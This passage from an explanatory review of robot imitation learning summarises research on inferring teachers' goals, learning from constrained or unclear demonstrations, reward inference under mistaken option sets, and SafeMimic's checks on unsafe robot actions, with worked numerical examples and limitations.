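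Their software tracks the objects in a video and divides it into segments in which one object moves. For each segment, it works out what the movement achieved and whether it also cleared a path for a later one. If it did both, the software compares the two possible goals by how efficient the movement was for each:

> P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the path − cost of finishing from there) / exp(−cost of the best path from the start).

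Say every 10 cm of movement adds a 1-point penalty. The storage area begins 20 cm away, but the box has to move 40 cm to be clear of the bowl. The person moves it 40 cm in a straight line. For the goal of clearing the way, the formula gives exp(−4) / exp(−4), or 1. For the goal of storing the crackers, it gives exp(−4) / exp(−2), or about 0.14, because the person moved the box further than necessary. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the box was just in the way is now 88%. Finally, the software collects the intended results and removes any that only prepared for a later one, such as having the bowl on the stove before serving the food.

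Huang and colleagues collected 96 videos of people cooking in a mock kitchen, with an object blocking one step of each task. Excluding videos where tracking failed badly, their method recovered the complete goal 47% of the time, compared with 26% for the best earlier method and 24% for a method that assumed the person intended everything they achieved. In one demonstration on a real robot, the person in the video had moved a box of sugar, but the robot left its own box alone because that box wasn't blocking anything.

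This method relies on demonstrators moving in a way that makes their goal clear. The coloured-tile experiments give some reason to doubt that they will, since many people who were supposed to be teaching hardly changed their behaviour. A person who carelessly pushes a box further than necessary would also mislead the software.

### Searching for a program that explains the demonstration

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, extend this idea from a choice between two goals to a search through short computer programs. A program might say that the utensils go into the pot upright, in order of size. It works on any set of utensils, because it finds and sorts whatever objects are in front of the robot. The search has four steps:

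1. Software reconstructs the demonstrated scene as a list of objects, their positions and relations such as "in" and "on".
2. A vision-language model proposes programs that might describe the task.
3. The system rejects programs that the demonstration doesn't satisfy. For the others, a planner looks for alternative ways to do the same task, and the system scores how sensible the teacher's way was in comparison.
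4. The vision-language model receives the scores and proposes improved programs, which the system scores in turn.

After several rounds, the robot applies the best program to a new scene and plans its own movements.

The scoring treats the teacher as noisily rational twice over, in choosing a plan and in carrying it out. People tend to prefer plans that are hard to get wrong, so a plan's cost takes account of many possible ways to carry it out:

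> F = −(1/β) log [average of exp(−β × cost) over the sampled attempts],

where a failed attempt adds 0 to the average. Take β = 1, and suppose one plan succeeds in one attempt out of ten, at a cost of 1, while another always succeeds at a cost of 2. The first plan has the cheapest single attempt, but its F is 3.3 and the second plan's is 2, so the model expects a teacher to prefer the second. A detour counts as evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better.

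The system also favors requirements that a demonstration meets but would rarely meet by chance. If only one in 50 efficient ways of moving a mug to a coaster keeps it upright, an upright demonstration is about 50 times as probable under a program that requires this as under one that doesn't. Scobee and Sastry's method used similar reasoning to learn that a lawn was off limits. This reasoning can uncover an important unstated rule, such as not spilling the coffee. But a teacher who holds even empty mugs upright out of habit will teach the robot an unnecessary rule, which is a form of over-literal copying.

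In a two-dimensional simulation, the robot saw three demonstrations of each task and then had to repeat the task with new objects and layouts. It succeeded on 59% of tasks that were mainly about where things go and in what order, compared with 22% when the vision-language model had to judge its own programs. When tasks also involved counting or conditions, the robot's success rate fell to 24%, compared with 14% when the model judged its own programs.

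Zandonati and colleagues then taught a real robot arm four long sorting and tidying tasks. The system found the intended program in 75% of cases, always for the same three tasks. Its plans for new scenes achieved the teacher's aim 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the rationality scoring, the rate after three demonstrations was 10%, although a baseline that also left out the scene reconstruction did better.

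These rates measure plans in digital reconstructions of the scenes. Some good plans failed on the physical arm, mostly because it missed or dropped an object. The arm carries out the whole plan without checking along the way. The robot can also do only what its planner supports, which in this version is picking up, moving and putting down objects.

The system estimates the probabilities of several programs, but the robot acts only on the most probable one. This discards information that matters for safety, such as the uncertainty that made the mail robot go around the spill. Zandonati and colleagues suggest using the remaining uncertainty to make teaching more interactive.

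### Teachers who point out what matters

A planner can't help if the recordings don't show which objects matter. In the coffee example from *CIVIL*, suppose the bowl is always 20 cm to the left of the cup. "Go to the cup", "go 20 cm to the right of the bowl" and the average of the two rules all fit the data exactly. If somebody then moves the bowl 30 cm, the second rule misses the cup by 30 cm and the average by 15 cm. *CIVIL* proves that, for a simple linear policy, infinitely many such rules fit equally well. More demonstrations don't help as long as the bowl stays 20 cm to the left of the cup.

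They therefore let the teacher give reasons. Before the demonstration, the teacher sticks small printed markers on important objects or places, which took participants less than 15 seconds in a coffee-making task. During the demonstration, the teacher can also say things like "pick up the cup". Training then has two phases:

1. Software finds the objects that the teacher marked or mentioned and hides the rest of each image. One network turns these masked images into a short list of features, some of which must give the positions of the markers. A policy learns to predict the teacher's actions from the features.
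2. Another network learns to produce the same features from the full images, so that the robot can work without markers or spoken hints.

The researchers also digitally remove the markers from the training images, because the robot could otherwise learn to depend on them. Like the gaze training described earlier for driving, markers show the learning system where to look, but they also give it an exact position.

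The robots did better than those trained with other methods, especially in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. In a user study, people needed fewer demonstrations and less total time to teach a task, even with the extra work of placing markers and speaking.

CIVIL assumes that the teacher mentions everything relevant, but people often avoid things without thinking about it and so don't mention them. Someone who says "pick up the cup" may also be steering around a wine glass. If the teacher doesn't mark or mention the glass, the software hides it in the first phase, and the second phase trains the robot to extract features that exclude it. The filter that stops the robot from following the bowl could therefore also make it less likely to detect a hazard. A developer could reduce this risk by asking teachers to name things to avoid as well as things to use.

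### Teachers held back by their equipment

A teacher may know what to do but be unable to show it. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the teacher uses a controller that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. The teacher has to move the arm across, then forward, then down, although the arm could do all three at once. A robot that copies the demonstrations learns these slow, separate movements.

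Their method, LfCD-GRIP, ignores the teacher's actions and learns only how close each situation is to the goal. It has four steps:

1. A network learns to score demonstrated situations. The goal scores 1, and each step further away multiplies the score by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.95.
2. The robot practises in simulation and earns a reward whenever its score rises.
3. When the robot passes through unfamiliar situations between two that the network scores confidently, the software fills in the scores between them.
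4. The network learns from the new scores, and the robot keeps practising.

The third step, which is new, rewards the robot in unfamiliar situations along a shortcut. An earlier method gave these situations a score of 0, which discouraged shortcuts. Suppose the robot leaves a demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it four steps later, when only 8 remain. The software treats the three situations in between as 17, 14 and 11 steps away, so their scores rise steadily from 0.42 to 0.57.

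On a real robot arm, the learned policy took 12 seconds to pick up a cube and behaviour cloning took 100. Li and colleagues call this ten times faster, though it is closer to eight. The task was simple, because the cube started in one of three places and the robot received its position directly instead of having to find it with a camera. In a simulated maze, the restricted demonstrator needed about 264 steps, the earlier method 113 and LfCD-GRIP about 100, so filling in the scores accounts for a small part of the improvement there.

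The method needs a task with a clear final state, and it assumes that the teacher would have gone faster if possible. In the maze, the robot could accelerate up to ten times as fast as the demonstrator, and every action it took was outside the demonstrator's limits. Li and colleagues say the limits in their simulations represent real cases where people restrict a robot's movements for safety and reliability. LfCD-GRIP can't distinguish such a limit from one caused by a bad joystick. If a teacher moves slowly because somebody is standing nearby, the robot learns to recognize progress toward the goal but discards the teacher's caution.

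Speed makes this mistake more serious. An arm following the same path eight times as fast would have 64 times the kinetic energy in a collision. Some of the time saved in the experiment came from moving along several axes at once, so the increase in energy was probably smaller. Li and colleagues report how long the task took but not the arm's speed or the force of its contacts.

### Which options did the teacher have?

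A reward learner can make the opposite mistake and treat a limitation as a preference. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

The error comes from the denominator of the noisily rational model, which covers all the available options, so the robot has to assume which options the person had. Suppose a teacher using a joystick can finish a task in either 4 or 5 minutes, and finishes in 4. The robot considers two hypotheses, either that the teacher likes speed and each minute subtracts 1 point, or that the teacher likes to go slowly and each minute adds 1 point. With β = 1 and even odds at the start, the robot's conclusion depends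 on which options it assumes the teacher had.

| Options the robot thinks the teacher had | Probability that the teacher likes speed |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 minutes (correct) | 73% |
| 2, 3, 4 or 5 minutes | 27% |
| 2, 3 or 4 minutes | 12% |

In the last row, the teacher's best available choice looks like the worst one, so the robot infers nearly the opposite of the truth. Adding the 5-minute option helps because the robot then has evidence that the teacher avoided something even slower.

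Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated grids with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. They looked at cases in which the robot mistakenly assumed the person had an option better than any they really had. If the robot's list of the person's options still included all the real ones, the mistake reduced its score by an average of 0.23 points. If the list also left out some real options, the average loss was 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7. The typical loss was zero in both cases, because most of the errors didn't change what the robot did.

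Some errors even helped the robot. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from the list of options they considered as from the list the robot assumes they considered, and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped. But the researchers chose most of the lists at random, and people's blind spots aren't random. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered stopping elsewhere to avoid the lava. This mistake lowered the robot's score by 0.67 points.

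They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since leaving out real ones seems to do the most damage. If a person does something that isn't on the list, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and switch to a safe default. It could also ask the teacher. For the slow arm, one question would settle whether the teacher was being careful or struggling with the joystick, which neither LfCD-GRIP nor a reward learner can work out from the recording.

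### Checking each copied movement

Most of these experiments didn't measure physical safety directly. The Counter-BC drivers had to avoid another car at the junction, but the researchers report a combined reward score rather than the number of collisions. Huang and colleagues counted correctly identified goals. Zandonati and colleagues recorded dropped objects as failed tasks but didn't report damage. SafeVLA-Bench showed that a robot can have a high success rate and still exceed safety limits.

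Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) counted unsafe actions in *SafeMimic*. Their wheeled robot learns household tasks from one video of a person. Because the robot's body is different, a movement that is safe for the person may not be safe for the robot. For example, a person can hold a saucepan by the handle and lower it into a sink, but the robot's arm would hit the sink's edge.

SafeMimic works as follows:

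1. Software divides the video into segments, such as going to the drawer or opening it, and translates the person's movements into the robot's point of view.
2. The robot samples several movements close to the person's.
3. Six networks estimate the chance that each movement will cause a particular failure: a collision of the arm, a collision of the base, a joint at its limit, too much force, a lost grip or a dropped object.
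4. The robot rejects movements for which any estimate is 0.7 or higher and tries the safest of the rest.
5. A vision-language model checks whether the segment has succeeded. If the robot gets stuck, it reverses its last movement and tries another. If that keeps failing, it goes back and grasps the object differently.

The networks learned from simulated failures, so the real robot didn't have to crash to train them. The researchers tested the robot five times on each of seven tasks, including storing an object in a drawer and loading an oven. A person watched and marked unsafe actions.

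| Method | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Copy the person's movements | 13.4% |
| Copy them, with the safety check | 0.5% |
| Try similar movements, no safety check | 14.2% |
| SafeMimic | 0.6% |

Direct copying never completed a task, while SafeMimic completed each one in at least 40% of attempts. The safety check made the robot safer but didn't make copying work. In some segments, copying got further without the check, because the networks had rejected movements that would have been fine. Trying other movements made the tasks possible, and in six of the seven tasks the robot had to change its grasp. Without the check, though, that search was about as dangerous as copying.

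The difference between 14.2% and 0.6% is large enough to be convincing, even with one robot and 35 attempts per method. But the remaining risk applies to every action, and the robot has to try many. On average, it took about 15 minutes to adapt each segment that involved handling an object. If each action independently has a 0.6% chance of being unsafe, a robot that tries 100 actions has a 45% chance of at least one unsafe action. Remembering successful attempts reduces this risk because the robot has fewer actions to explore, up to 67% fewer in later trials.

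All unsafe actions also count equally in the percentages, whether an arm brushes a cupboard or a bottle falls on the floor. Bahety and colleagues chose the six kinds of failure in advance, so the networks give no estimate for others, such as spilling hot water while keeping hold of the pan. Each estimate also covers only the next movement. If that movement leads to a position from which every next step is dangerous, the robot has to undo it, which is possible after opening a drawer but not after dropping an object.
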